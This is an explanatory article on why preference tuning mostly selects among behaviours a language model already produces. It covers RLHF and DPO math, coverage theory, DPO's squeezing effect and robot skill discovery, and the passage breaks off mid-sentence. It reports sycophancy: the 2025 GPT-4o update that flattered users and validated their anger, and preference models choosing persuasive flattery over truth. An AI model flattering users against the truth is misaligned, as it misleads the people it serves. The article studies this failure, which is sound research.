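# When feedback can only select among behaviors an AI system already has

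## What does it mean for feedback to select rather than build?

Developers shape AI systems largely through feedback. The system does something, a person or a program scores it or compares it with an alternative, and a training procedure makes the better-rated behavior more likely. Only things the system has done can be scored. If the behavior developers want almost never occurs, it gets almost no scores, and training strengthens the best of whatever did occur. Researchers disagree about how much this limits what feedback can achieve, partly because a behavior can be missing in several ways, which respond differently to feedback.

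### A choice between flattery and rudeness

Suppose a company wants an assistant that politely tells users when they are wrong. A user writes that an investment that loses 50 percent and then gains 50 percent is back where it started. The assistant produces two replies, and a rater picks the better one. One reply praises the user's grasp of percentages. The other says the investment is down by a quarter and adds that a child could have worked it out. In every pair the raters see, one reply flatters the user and the other corrects them rudely.

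Raters who care most about accuracy will pick the rude reply, and training will yield an assistant that corrects people and insults them. Raters who mind the insult will pick the flattery. The polite correction is the *target behavior*, meaning what the developers want the system to do, including in situations that never came up in training. It is outside the assistant's *repertoire*, the behaviors it produces often enough during training for feedback to affect them. Feedback instead selects a *substitute*, a behavior from the repertoire that scores well but is not the target.

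The choices still carry some information. Some rude replies are milder than others, and a rater who sees two of them will pick the milder one. If the assistant produces new replies after each round of training, each batch may be a little milder than the last. This process can reach a polite correction only if there are intermediate replies for raters to prefer along the way. If the company collects its pairs only once, raters can choose nothing milder than the mildest reply in that set.

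Real comparison data are less stark than this. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of human comparisons and found the preferred replies only somewhat more validating than the rejected ones. Ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) came closer to the invented case. It tested how truthful replies fared against persuasive sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. The experimenters drew 4,096 sycophantic replies at a time and used a preference model, trained to predict human choices, to pick the best. Selecting from this pool yielded more persuasive flattery, and both people and preference models chose it over the truth in a non-negligible share of cases.

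### How developers train a language model

A *policy* is the rule, usually a probability distribution, by which a system chooses its next action. A language model's action is to choose the next token, a word or piece of a word, given all the text so far. In *Large Language Model Post-Training*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) express the probability of a whole reply as the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given the ones before, so small disadvantages compound. A reply that needs twenty successive choices, each with a probability of one third, comes up about once in 3.5 billion attempts. Hardly any reply has a probability of exactly zero, so when people say that a model "cannot" produce something, they usually mean that it would take too many attempts to appear in practice.

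Developers first train the policy to predict the next token across a large body of text, a stage called *pretraining*. Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, puts the usual amount at between 5 and 50 trillion tokens or more. The result is a *base model*, which continues text and has no particular tendency to answer questions. Lambert's example is the opening "The president of the United States in 2006 was". A base model continued with George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. A model with further training gave the name, added a sentence about his two terms, and stopped.

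Further training usually starts with demonstrations. People or other models write good replies to a range of prompts, and developers train the model to reproduce them token by token. Because the replies come from outside the model, they can include things it would not have produced by itself. *Preference tuning* comes next and uses judgments of which of two or more outputs is better. It has two common forms.

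In the older form, developers proceed as follows:

1. They sample two replies to the same prompt and have a rater choose between them.
2. They train a second network, the reward model, to give each reply a number such that the gap between the two numbers predicts the choice. Equal numbers mean a 50 percent chance for either reply; a gap of one point means about 73 percent for the higher.
3. The language model writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring replies more likely.

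Step 3 also includes a *KL penalty*, which grows as the model's output distribution moves away from that of the *reference policy*, the model as it stood when tuning began. In theory, the best solution under this penalty is the reference policy with each reply's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. This form of tuning is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, though Lambert notes that much of the feedback now comes from AI systems.

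The newer form, direct preference optimization (DPO), drops the separate reward model. For each pair, training raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the reference policy. Lambert credits DPO with 80 percent or more of the final performance at far lower cost. It usually trains on a fixed set of pairs, and the model writes nothing new during training, so the source of the pairs matters a good deal. If they are the model's own samples, the model could already produce the preferred reply, but if a person or a stronger model wrote that reply, the pair works partly as a demonstration.

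In the invented case, the reward model might learn to reward correction and courtesy separately from thousands of choices that favor rude corrections over flattery and milder replies over harsher ones. It would then give a polite correction a very high score. But that score has an effect only if the language model writes such a reply, and step 3 cannot supply one.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) states this dependence exactly for an idealized version of RLHF. When a user has a false belief, the change in how often the model agrees is proportional to the share of its replies that agreed before tuning multiplied by the share that didn't. If either share is close to zero, tuning changes little unless the rewards favor one kind of reply extremely strongly. Roughly the same is true of drawing several replies and keeping the one with the highest reward, which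 involves no training.

An update to GPT-4o shows how selection can shift the balance between two behaviors that a model already has. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The company released it on April 25, 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later because it flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user feedback sometimes favors agreeable replies. The previous version gave more balanced answers, so the model already had that behavior. The invented company has a harder problem, because reweighting its feedback would not produce a reply that its assistant does not already write.

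Zhao and colleagues distinguish *policy reshaping* from *effective support expansion*. Policy reshaping shifts probability among behaviors that the model already produces with more than negligible frequency. Effective support expansion raises a behavior from below that threshold to above it. They classify preference tuning on fixed pairs as usually reshaping and reinforcement learning as often reshaping, though strong exploration or feedback on intermediate steps can turn reinforcement learning into expansion. Lambert holds a related view, which he calls the elicitation theory, that the base model limits what later training can achieve and that this training has mostly worked to reach that limit. He leaves open whether this still describes reinforcement learning at the scale laboratories now run it.

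### Three ways for a behavior to be missing

Selecting and building are easier to tell apart once we know what the model lacked. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) proposes two measurements. The first, *effective support*, is whether the model produces a complete success within the number of samples that training allows. The second is whether the model can carry out each *primitive*, a single step of the longer behavior, when given that step alone. Together they distinguish three situations that the invented assistant could be in.

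**The behavior is rare.** The assistant might write a polite correction once in ten thousand replies. Raters who see one pair per prompt would see a correction in about one of every 5,000 pairs and could easily miss it. A training run that draws 64 replies to each of 2,000 prompts would produce about 13 corrections, enough for an automatic scorer to find and reward. Qu calls the result amplification. It is fair to say that feedback can only select in this case, but selection is all the developers need.

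**The assistant has the parts but never combines them.** It may find the error when a user asks it to check a calculation, and be courteous when it declines an invitation, yet never do both when a user is confidently wrong. Qu calls this composition-limited. If training produces even a few complete successes, rewarding them can establish a combination the model hardly ever used before, and "mere selection" starts to seem like an inaccurate description. If training produces none, a reward for complete success has nothing to reinforce.

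**A needed skill is missing.** An assistant that cannot work with percentages will not find the error, no matter which responses its raters prefer. They can make it gentler or more hesitant about numbers, but these only substitute for finding the error. Qu calls this case acquisition-limited, and the usual remedy is to teach the missing skill through other training first.

Qu tested the scheme on three small language models with a toy task on five-digit strings. Operation F moves the first digit to the end, and operation G adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry. Each problem required two to four operations in sequence, with at least one of each kind. Qu gave copies of each model different lessons and then put all of them through the same reinforcement learning, which rewarded only a fully correct sequence. The table shows the percentage of single attempts at new problems that succeeded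 before and after the reinforcement learning.

| Lessons before reinforcement learning | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F and G, never combined | 0 → 0 | 0 → 47.6 | 0 → 0 |
| F and G, then 100 combined examples | 6.4 → 45.2 | 54.8 → 97.9 | 4.6 → 31.1 |
| F and G, then 300 combined examples | 75.1 → 98.8 | 96.0 → 98.9 | 19.2 → 86.8 |
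| F only, then 300 combined examples | 0.3 → 17.2 | 0.1 → 23.4 | 0.5 → 39.9 |

In the second row, all three models performed F and G almost perfectly when Qu asked for either alone, but none solved a single test problem in 64 attempts each. Two of them learned nothing from reinforcement learning, while Gemma went from solving none of the test problems to solving nearly half. Qu went back to the training logs and found that Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 tries before reinforcement learning began. Those six problems were apparently enough to start from. A model that solves no test problems may therefore still solve some training problems.

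The last row does not fit the scheme well. Those models scored at or near zero on G alone, so G should count as absent, yet they used it correctly inside some complete solutions and improved with reward. A model can evidently have a skill in one setting and fail to show it in another. Qu concedes that the experiment does not show that testing the parts predicts anything beyond what counting complete successes does. The models are also very small, and the task is artificial. The experimenter defined its parts, and nobody has a comparable list of parts for a behavior like tact.

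All of these results come from *sparse reward*, which credits only complete success. *Dense reward* also credits partial progress, and it weakens the claim that feedback can only select. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained a model on one competition mathematics problem, which it initially solved in 3.9 percent of attempts. Sparse reward raised that rate to 10.2 percent, while dense reward, which gave credit for any of five intermediate steps, raised it to 92.2 percent. Some of the solutions combined steps differently from the reference solution. The researchers had also trained a copy of the model away from the right answer until it never gave it. That copy's success rate stayed at zero under both kinds of reward, although with dense reward it recovered some of the intermediate steps. The large gain therefore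 came on a problem that the model could already sometimes solve, with a reward designed for that problem by people who knew the solution.

### The same problem in animal training

Animal trainers knew the problem decades earlier. In *The Experimental Analysis of Behavior*, a 1957 article in American Scientist, the psychologist B. F. Skinner defined a reinforcer as a consequence that makes further responding more probable. A trainer can only reward a response that occurs, and a pigeon may never peck a given spot on a wall. Skinner's remedy was shaping by successive approximations, in which the trainer feeds the bird for turning slightly toward the spot, then only for moving toward it, then only for touching it. A hungry pigeon usually reached the last step in two or three minutes. Skinner acknowledged that the pecking movement itself tended to appear already formed.

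Keller Breland, who had helped Skinner shape a pigeon to bowl in 1943, went on to train animals commercially with Marian Breland. *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) describes a series of their failures. Pigs learned to carry wooden coins to a piggy bank for food, and at first they did it briskly. Over weeks or months, they began to drop the coins, root at them and toss them in the air. One pig eventually needed ten minutes to move four coins about six feet and no longer earned enough to eat. The Brelands used the term "instinctive drift" for the way learned behavior gives way to the species' own ways of getting food.

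The pigs' case only partly parallels that of the flattering assistant. Flattery becomes more common because raters choose it, whereas rooting brought the pigs no reward and delayed their meals. The pigs had also already mastered the target behavior. Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) thought the process was closer to Pavlovian conditioning, in which a signal that regularly precedes food comes to trigger feeding behavior whether or not that behavior is rewarded.

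## Why does preference tuning favor behavior the system already produces?

In RLHF, the policy that best balances reward against the KL penalty has an exact formula, in which a reply's final probability depends on both its starting probability and its reward. A reply that starts out rare enough therefore stays rare, even if it has the highest reward. The model must also produce a reply during training before that reply can be rewarded, a separate obstacle that weakening the penalty does not remove.

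### The best policy under a KL penalty

Take a single prompt and let y stand for any possible reply. The reference policy gives it probability p₀(y), the model in training gives it probability p(y), its reward is r(y), and β is the weight of the penalty. Training tries to maximize

> J(p) = Σ p(y) r(y) − β Σ p(y) log [p(y) / p₀(y)]

where both sums run over all possible replies and the logarithm is the natural one. The first sum is the model's average reward. The second is the KL divergence, which measures how far the model has moved. A model that has not moved pays nothing. A model that always writes a reply it used to write once in a thousand times pays β × log 1,000, or about 6.9β.

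A short proof in *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) starts from the answer. Define a new distribution q by multiplying each starting probability by a factor that grows with the reward:

> q(y) = p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here Z is the sum of p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all replies, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this equation for the reward gives r(y) = β log [q(y)/p₀(y)] + β log Z. When we put that back into J, the terms with p₀ cancel and leave

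> J(p) = β log Z − β Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)]

The term β log Z is the same for every policy p. The remaining sum is the KL divergence of p from q, which is never negative and is zero only when p equals q. So q is the unique best policy.

The formula also limits how much any reply can gain. Z is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's replies, so it cannot be smaller than exp(r/β) for the worst reply. It follows that

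> q(y) / p₀(y) ≤ exp((highest reward − lowest reward) / β)

A reply comes close to this ceiling only if it has the highest reward and the reference policy almost always produces the worst replies. If decent replies are already common, they raise Z, so every other reply gains less.

### A worked example

Suppose the assistant made by the previous section's invented company flatters the user in about 80 percent of replies, for a reward of 0, and corrects the user rudely in 20 percent, for a reward of 0.8. It writes a polite correction once in a billion replies, for a reward of 1. The raters are right to like the polite correction best. Let β be 0.1.

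Suppose first that the model always gives one kind of reply. Always correcting politely would get a reward of 1 minus a penalty of 0.1 × log 1,000,000,000, about 2.07, for a total of −1.07. Always correcting rudely would get a reward of 0.8 minus a penalty of 0.16, for a total of 0.64. Leaving the model as it was would give 0.16. Always correcting politely has the highest reward but the lowest total, because it would require such a large change from the model's original behavior.

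The exact optimum is close to constant rudeness:

| Reply | Starting probability | Reward | exp(r/β) | Product | Tuned probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite correction (target) | 1 in a billion | 1 | 22,026 | 0.000022 | about 4 in 100 million |
| Rude correction (substitute) | 20% | 0.8 | 2,981 | 596 | 99.9% |
| Flattery (default) | 80% | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1% |

The polite correction gains the most in relative terms, becoming 37 times as likely, compared with five times for the rude correction. But the assistant still writes the polite correction only about once in 27 million replies.

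At this β, the polite correction would become as likely as the rude one if it started at about 2.7 percent, or if the starting probabilities stayed the same and raters valued it at 2.7 instead of 1. The company could also weaken the penalty by lowering β. The starting odds are 200 million to one in favor of rudeness, and the polite correction's advantage in reward multiplies its odds by exp(0.2/β), so the two become equally likely when β falls to about 0.0105. Near that point, the optimal share of polite corrections rises abruptly, from about 0.01 percent of replies at a β of 0.02 to 71 percent at 0.01.

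### Tuning as Bayesian updating

The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior probability of a hypothesis by how well it fits the evidence. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat the reference policy as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. The tuned model is then the posterior, which is the reference policy updated on the feedback.

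In the example, the feedback favors the polite correction over the rude one by a factor of about 7.4, but the prior favors the rude one by a factor of 200 million, so the rude one remains far more likely. Similarly, a patient who tests positive for an extremely rare disease is more likely to have it than before, but still probably doesn't. The weaker the penalty, the more the evidence counts. Halving β squares the factor, from 7.4 to about 55. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes the same range, in which the evidence produces a modest update under a strong penalty and is treated as close to absolute truth under a weak one.

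The penalty holds back the best reply, but Korbak and colleagues point out that without it, the optimal model would produce only the single highest-scoring text. This would be true even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and training explored every possible text. They cite tasks including translation, summarization and code generation, where models trained for reward alone became repetitive or less fluent. The penalty preserves the original model's variety, but it also keeps that model's rare replies rare.

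Tuning can fail in two ways. Developers can define a posterior that does not describe what they want, or training can fail to reach the posterior they defined. With β at 0.1, the company has the first problem, because even a flawless training algorithm would produce a rude assistant. If it lowers β to 0.01, the optimum is a mostly polite assistant, and the difficulty is then training the model to reach that optimum.

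### The sampling barrier

The formula assumes that training can take every reply's reward into account. In practice, a reply the model never writes during training gets no reward, however good it is.

Suppose the company draws a million samples. The chance that at least one is a polite correction is about 0.1 percent. In the other 99.9 percent of training runs, the samples contain only flattery and rudeness, so the reward of 1 is never given. A billion samples would raise the chance to 63 percent. Changing β doesn't affect these figures at the start of training, because the model is still the reference policy.

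Calculating every push exactly would not help the company much either. Under the simplest form of policy gradient, the family of reinforcement learning algorithms developers usually use for tuning, the expected push on a reply's score is its probability multiplied by the difference between its reward and the average reward. At the start, the average reward is 0.16, and the push on the polite correction would be about 150 million times weaker than the push on the rude one.

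Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) proved in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* that the number of scored samples needed to learn a correct reply depends on how likely the base model already is to give it. If that probability is α, policy gradient can make the reply nearly certain with a number of samples that grows roughly in proportion to 1/α. In the worst case, no method does substantially better. If the base model does no better on a prompt than random guessing, the number can grow exponentially with the length of the reply. The proof covers a simplified model in which only the final layer learns, each prompt has exactly one correct reply, and a clear margin separates right tokens from wrong ones.

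Those results apply when the scorer evaluates only finished replies. If it can check the reply after every token, the number of checks needed grows only linearly with length, because the model gets credit for each correct step before it completes the reply. This fits what Clay and colleagues found with dense reward on their competition problem.

### How much coverage does learning need?

*Coverage* is the probability a model assigns to good outputs before tuning. Two groups of theorists have developed precise measures of it, but they use the word somewhat differently.

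*The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measures how much less likely a model is to produce a reply than a policy that performs the task well. Its *coverage profile*, Cov_N, is the probability that a reply from the good policy is at least N times less likely under the model, so a lower value means better coverage. If the good policy always writes the polite correction, the invented assistant is a billion times less likely to write it, so Cov_N is 1 for every N up to a billion and 0 for any larger N.

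The measure is tied to best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes N replies and a scorer keeps the best. Chen and colleagues proved that with about N samples, success falls short of the good policy's by an amount of the same order as Cov_N. Good coverage is therefore necessary and sufficient for best-of-N to work. Some form of coverage is also thought to be necessary for reinforcement learning methods such as GRPO, which scores several replies to the same prompt against one another, but they did not prove this.

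The paper's main theorem shows how coverage arises when developers train a model by maximum likelihood, the general form of next-token prediction. With high probability, the model's coverage profile relative to the data improves as the number of training examples, n, grows, and part of the remaining error shrinks further as N grows. The bound does not depend directly on reply length. The theorem assumes that some model of the chosen type matches the data's distribution exactly and that training finds the model with the highest likelihood.

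Cross-entropy, the usual measure of pretraining progress, averages the model's errors over all the data, and for whole replies it generally grows with their length. Coverage instead depends on how often the model gives a reply far too low a probability. In an experiment on finding paths through graphs, cross-entropy kept falling during training while coverage at times got worse. Coverage also better predicted whether the model would succeed when given many attempts.

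The theorem compares the model with its training data, so it can guarantee coverage of a task only if the data contain successful replies at a reasonable rate. Chen and colleagues give the example of an event so rare that it never appears in the training set. A maximum likelihood model may assign it a probability of zero. The average error is then infinite, but the coverage profile hardly changes because so little of the data is affected. A model can therefore cover its data very well and still lack the behavior its developers want.

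*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) defines the *coverage coefficient* as the largest factor by which the optimum of the KL-penalized objective raises the probability of any reply to any prompt. This coefficient cannot exceed the ceiling derived above, and it indicates roughly how many replies one must draw from the reference policy to get a high reward by chance.

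In this example, weakening the penalty corrects the goal of training but greatly increases the sampling needed to reach it. With β at 0.1, the optimum rarely uses the polite correction, so there is little to search for and the coefficient is only 37. With β at 0.01, the optimum uses it in 71 percent of replies, and the coefficient rises to about 700 million.

Foster and colleagues proved that this difficulty is sometimes unavoidable. Their theorem covers every algorithm that learns about replies only by drawing samples, including samples from adjusted versions of the model. Such an algorithm must either obtain rewards for at least an eighth as many replies as exist, or draw a number of samples that grows with the coverage coefficient. The required number of samples grows only up to a limit that is exponential in 1/β and another that depends on how many features the model uses to describe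 a reply.

The proof uses a single prompt with one hidden good reply. An algorithm can either adjust the model blindly until that reply becomes likely, which takes exponentially long when there are many features, or keep sampling from the reference policy until the reply appears. As in the work on policy gradients, only the model's final layer can change, and the result describes the hardest case, so a typical problem may be easier.

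The limit applies to computation, and the number of judgments raters have to make can be much smaller. An earlier algorithm, XPO, deliberately seeks out informative replies, and the number of judgments it needs depends on the number of features, regardless of coverage. But nobody knows how to run it efficiently. An ordinary online version of DPO keeps sampling new pairs from the current model without deliberately searching for informative ones. In the worst case, it needs about as many judgments as the coverage coefficient.

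Foster and colleagues also designed an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that needs few judgments and does as little sampling as the theorem allows, up to polynomial factors. It draws many replies from the reference policy and initially obtains a reward for a reply only when its features differ enough from those of replies already scored. So in this setting, good coverage is both necessary and sufficient for efficient learning.

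They found a more efficient method for cases in which the optimal policy can itself choose one token at a time in the form their model allows. The method explores token by token, so its efficiency depends on how much the reference policy underrates each token rather than the whole reply. If a reply needs twenty choices and the reference policy gives each a probability of one third, the relevant factor drops from 3.5 billion to 3.

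### Where DPO moves probability

DPO is designed to reach the same optimum as RLHF but adds its own bias. Training can widen the gap between the preferred and rejected replies, as intended, while making both less likely. The lost probability then goes to replies outside the pair.

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, worked out where the probability taken from a rejected token tends to go. A language model gives every candidate token a score, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. When training pushes a rejected token down, its score falls and every other token's score rises in proportion to the probability that token already has, so the most likely of the others rises the most. Since probabilities must add up to 1, tokens whose scores rise less can end up less likely than before.

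The table shows one such update for four tokens, with invented starting probabilities. The update acts directly on the scores, with a step size of 1.

| Token | When the rejected token is rare | When the rejected token is common |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% → 80.3% | 35% → 51.6% |
| B | 20% → 13.9% | 10% → 11.5% |
| C | 9% → 5.6% | 5% → 5.5% |
| Rejected | 1% → 0.2% | 50% → 31.5% |

When the rejected token is rare, its probability can fall by at most one percentage point, yet token A's rises by more than ten. Almost all of that gain comes from B and C, which were not rejected. When the rejected token is common, all three alternatives gain. Ren and Sutherland call the first pattern the *squeezing effect*. They proved that in simple softmax models, the rejected option loses probability and the most likely remaining option gains it. More broadly, likely options tend to gain and unlikely ones tend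 to lose, but there are exceptions. This tendency is stronger when the model already concentrates its probability on a few options.

This matters for DPO because people or other models often write the pairs, so the model in training may assign both replies a low probability, as in the table's middle column. If the pairs come from the model's own recent samples, the rejected reply is usually more probable, and the squeezing is weaker. Ren and Sutherland offer this as one reason DPO tends to work better on a model's own samples.

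The researchers tested the account on models with between 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters, using 5,000 preference pairs from each of two public collections. During DPO, the preferred replies, the rejected replies and rephrasings of both all became less likely, although the gap between preferred and rejected kept growing. To find where the probability went, the researchers recorded the model's own top choice at each word of the preferred reply. The average log-probability of those top choices rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data, faster than that of the preferred replies had risen when the model simply learned to imitate them.

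In the case of the invented company, a polite correction that is already unlikely could become even less likely without anyone having rejected it. Training on pairs where a polite correction is the preferred reply would directly push its probability up, though these experiments show that other effects of training sometimes outweigh that push.

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) found that the probability some answers lose during training does not simply go to answers that were already likely. The researchers trained models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they taught a model to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "Yes" often rose sharply. In one small model, the probability of "No", the preferred answer, fell from 85 percent to 1 percent at its lowest point. The paper attributes this to how similarly the model represents "No" and "Never"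 internally. The difference between the two representations can point in an unrelated direction, and training raises the probability of words that lie in that direction.

In safety training, DPO also made the preferred behavior less common. Researchers used it to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, with refusals as the preferred replies, and the model's refusal rate fell from 74.4 to 33.4 percent. The rate did not fall when they removed the training pairs whose two replies the model represented most similarly.

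That remedy suggests that the problem lies partly in the choice of pairs. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle images and text, similarly attributes squeezing to rejected answers to which the model already assigns low probability and to a failure to limit their influence, not to an inherent flaw in preference tuning. Ren and Sutherland reduced the effect by first training the model to imitate both the preferred and the rejected replies, so that the rejected ones were no longer rare when DPO began. After four passes of DPO, ChatGPT preferred the resulting model's replies to those of an ordinary DPO model 69 percent of the time, and Claude did so 60 percent.

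### Limits of the argument

No reply has a probability of exactly zero. If one did, the formula would keep it at zero whatever its reward. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that when the reference policy gives every reply some probability, the KL-penalized optimum does too, so strictly speaking, tuning rules nothing out. But this is also true of a reply that appears once in 27 million attempts. Qu notes that a finite number of samples cannot distinguish such a reply from one with zero probability, and a training run also draws only a finite number of samples.

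**Replies share parameters.** The formula assumes that training can set each reply's probability separately. A real network uses the same parameters for all replies, so rewarding one also changes the probability of others. When Ren and Sutherland trained models to imitate preferred replies, rephrasings that the models had never seen also became more likely at first. The polite correction could become more likely in the same way if the assistant learned accuracy from some replies and courtesy from others. If the two qualities vary independently and tuning makes each ten times as common, their combination becomes a hundred times as common, without the assistant ever having written it in training. A reply that started at one in 10,000 would rise to one in 100, which is common enough to be easily sampled and rewarded. A reply that started at one in a billion would still be only one in ten million.

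Because replies share parameters, training on one can also make unwanted replies more likely. In the same imitation experiments, the models became more likely to answer a question with the reply to a different training question. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this may explain some fabricated answers. The fall in refusals that Razin and colleagues observed is another unwanted effect of training on related replies.

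Developers can tune repeatedly, using the tuned model as the new reference policy each time. Each round multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β) again, so ten rounds with β at 0.1 have the same optimum as one round with β at 0.01. In the example, the polite correction would reach about 25 percent after nine rounds and 71 percent after ten. The ceiling on growth compounds in the same way.

This calculation assumes that every round reaches its exact optimum. The first round would have to make the polite correction 37 times as likely, but a million samples would almost certainly not contain one. Unless shared parameters happen to raise its probability, later rounds can only reinforce rude replies. Ren and Sutherland warn of a related danger, that repeated DPO could amplify a model's existing biases from one round to the next.

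**Training rarely follows the formula exactly.** Developers usually stop well before the optimum, and *Conditioning Predictive Models* reports that an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping once the model has moved a certain distance. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their Bayesian account does not explain why reward rose roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence in earlier RLHF experiments. The formula is better at showing which replies the objective favors than at predicting how far a training run will move the model.

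When the penalty is very small or absent, it no longer limits how much a behavior can grow, and the optimum in the example is an assistant that always corrects politely. But training can still only reinforce behaviors that appear in the samples. If the million samples contain only flattery and rudeness, the highest available reward is 0.8, and training moves the model toward constant rudeness. As this happens, the model produces fewer alternatives and becomes less likely to discover polite correction.

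*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this narrowing to the goal of maximizing average reward, which a KL penalty counteracts but doesn't replace. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's probability, so that the model learns to produce outcomes in proportion to their rewards. In the example, that would mean about 56 percent polite corrections and 44 percent rude ones. At the start of training, a polite correction would count a billion times as heavily as usual, but it would still appear only about once in a billion replies.

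## What happens when an agent can only choose among skills it has learned?

Nobody can list everything a language model might write, but researchers who train simulated robots can give an agent a numbered set of behaviors and use reward only to pick one. This lets them observe what selection misses and, in small cases, prove it. In the same field, feedback has also built behaviors from scratch, including a backflip that a simulated robot learned from people's choices between short video clips.

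At each moment, an agent is in some *state*, such as the positions and speeds of its joints, and its policy picks an action, such as a set of forces on those joints. A *skill* is a learned way of acting that a higher-level controller can select by setting an extra input to the policy, a label z. For example, the agent might hop forward when z is 7 and fall on its face when z is 12.

### Learning skills without a reward

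Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, proposed a way to learn skills before anyone has chosen a task. Their method, DIAYN, favors skills that an observer could tell apart by watching which states the agent visits. Training repeats four steps:

1. The program draws a label z at random, with every label equally likely, and the agent keeps it for a whole episode.
2. A second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability of each label from each state the agent visits.
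3. The agent receives a reward of log q(z|s) − log p(z), where q(z|s) is the discriminator's probability for the true label in state s and p(z) is the label's probability before anyone looks.
4. Training adjusts the discriminator to predict labels better and the agent to earn more reward.

With 50 skills, p(z) is 0.02. If the discriminator can only guess, the reward is zero. If it identifies the skill with certainty, the reward is log 50, or about 3.9. The full objective is

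> F = H(Z) − H(Z|S) + H(A|S,Z)

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first two terms make up the mutual information between skills and states, which is how much an observer learns about the skill by seeing a state. The last term favors skills that act as randomly as they can while remaining recognizable, which pushes them into separate regions. The discriminator looks at states and not actions because some actions have no visible effect. An observer cannot tell how hard a robot grips a cup that does not move.

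Without any task reward, a simulated two-legged runner called the half-cheetah learned to run forward and backward at various speeds, do flips and fall over. The hopper, which has one leg, learned to balance, hop and dive. Some of each robot's skills scored well on the standard running task, so picking the best one would have been a reasonable way to solve it.

Picking a skill did not work for the ant, a four-legged robot. It learned to walk along many kinds of curves but never in a straight line. Walking in curves made the skills easy to tell apart, and nothing in the objective used to learn them favored going straight. The standard task rewards running straight ahead and also gives a bonus for surviving, so an ant that does nothing scores about 1,000, and no learned skill scored higher.

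*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision* (2025) describes a similar failure in a navigation task. None of the skills DIAYN learned reached the goal, because an agent can behave distinctively in many places that aren't useful for the task. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) constructs an environment in which every set of skills that maximizes DIAYN's objective explores strictly worse than another available policy.

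Eysenbach and colleagues also used a demonstration to choose the skill. Given the states an expert passed through, they ran the skill that the discriminator rated most likely to have produced them. The half-cheetah copied an expert that stood upright, one that flipped and one that fell on its face, but it failed to copy a handstand. In a larger test of 600 imitation tasks, agents with 50 skills came closer to the expert than agents with five. The discriminator's confidence also predicted how close the copy would be, which could warn a user that no skill fits. The 600 tasks were fairly easy, though, because the "experts" were skills from other runs of the same algorithm.

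How often an agent practices each skill also affects how many skills it ends up with. An earlier method, Variational Intrinsic Control, learns how often to use each skill and soon favors those that are already distinctive. The others then get no practice and do not improve. When Eysenbach and colleagues let their own method, DIAYN, learn these frequencies, the effective number of skills fell by a factor of about ten. DIAYN normally avoids this by choosing each skill with equal probability.

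### Why a set of skills leaves gaps

Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how much such methods must miss. They considered an idealized learner that maximizes the mutual information between skills and states, in a world with a finite number of states and with rewards that depend only on the state.

We can describe each policy by the share of time it spends in each state, with earlier moments counting for more. In a world with three states, a policy is three numbers that add up to 1, so we can draw it as a point in a triangle. An agent that flips a coin before each episode to choose between two policies will, on average, land on the line between their points. The achievable points therefore fill a convex polytope, a solid shape with flat sides and no dents.

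If ρ(s) is the share of time in state s and r(s) is the reward there, the average reward is the sum of ρ(s) × r(s) over all states. This sum is linear in ρ, so no point inside the polytope gives a higher average reward than the best corner. Each corner is also the best choice for some reward. To have the best policy for any reward, an agent would need a policy for every corner.

The mutual information equals the average KL divergence of the skills' state distributions from their overall average. Maximizing it pushes every skill to a corner, so each skill is optimal for some reward. It also leaves all the skills equally far from the average, and any policy closer to the average gets zero probability.

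A counting argument limits the number of skills. Let |S| be the number of states and |A| the number of actions. There are |S| unknowns: |S| − 1 numbers that specify the average, since the shares must add up to 1, and the common distance. Each skill adds one equation, which sets its distance from the average equal to the common distance. With |S| skills, the equations fix all the unknowns, and another skill could satisfy them only by coincidence. Assuming no such coincidence, the learner finds at most |S| distinct skills, and requesting more produces duplicates. The polytope can have up to |A|^|S| corners, so in a world with 10 states and 4 actions, the learner finds at most 10 skills for up to 1,048,576 corners.

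The learner may find even fewer skills. One of the paper's examples has three states but yields only two skills, and an invented case shows how this happens. Suppose a robot moves among three rooms, and everything it can do is a mixture of three policies:
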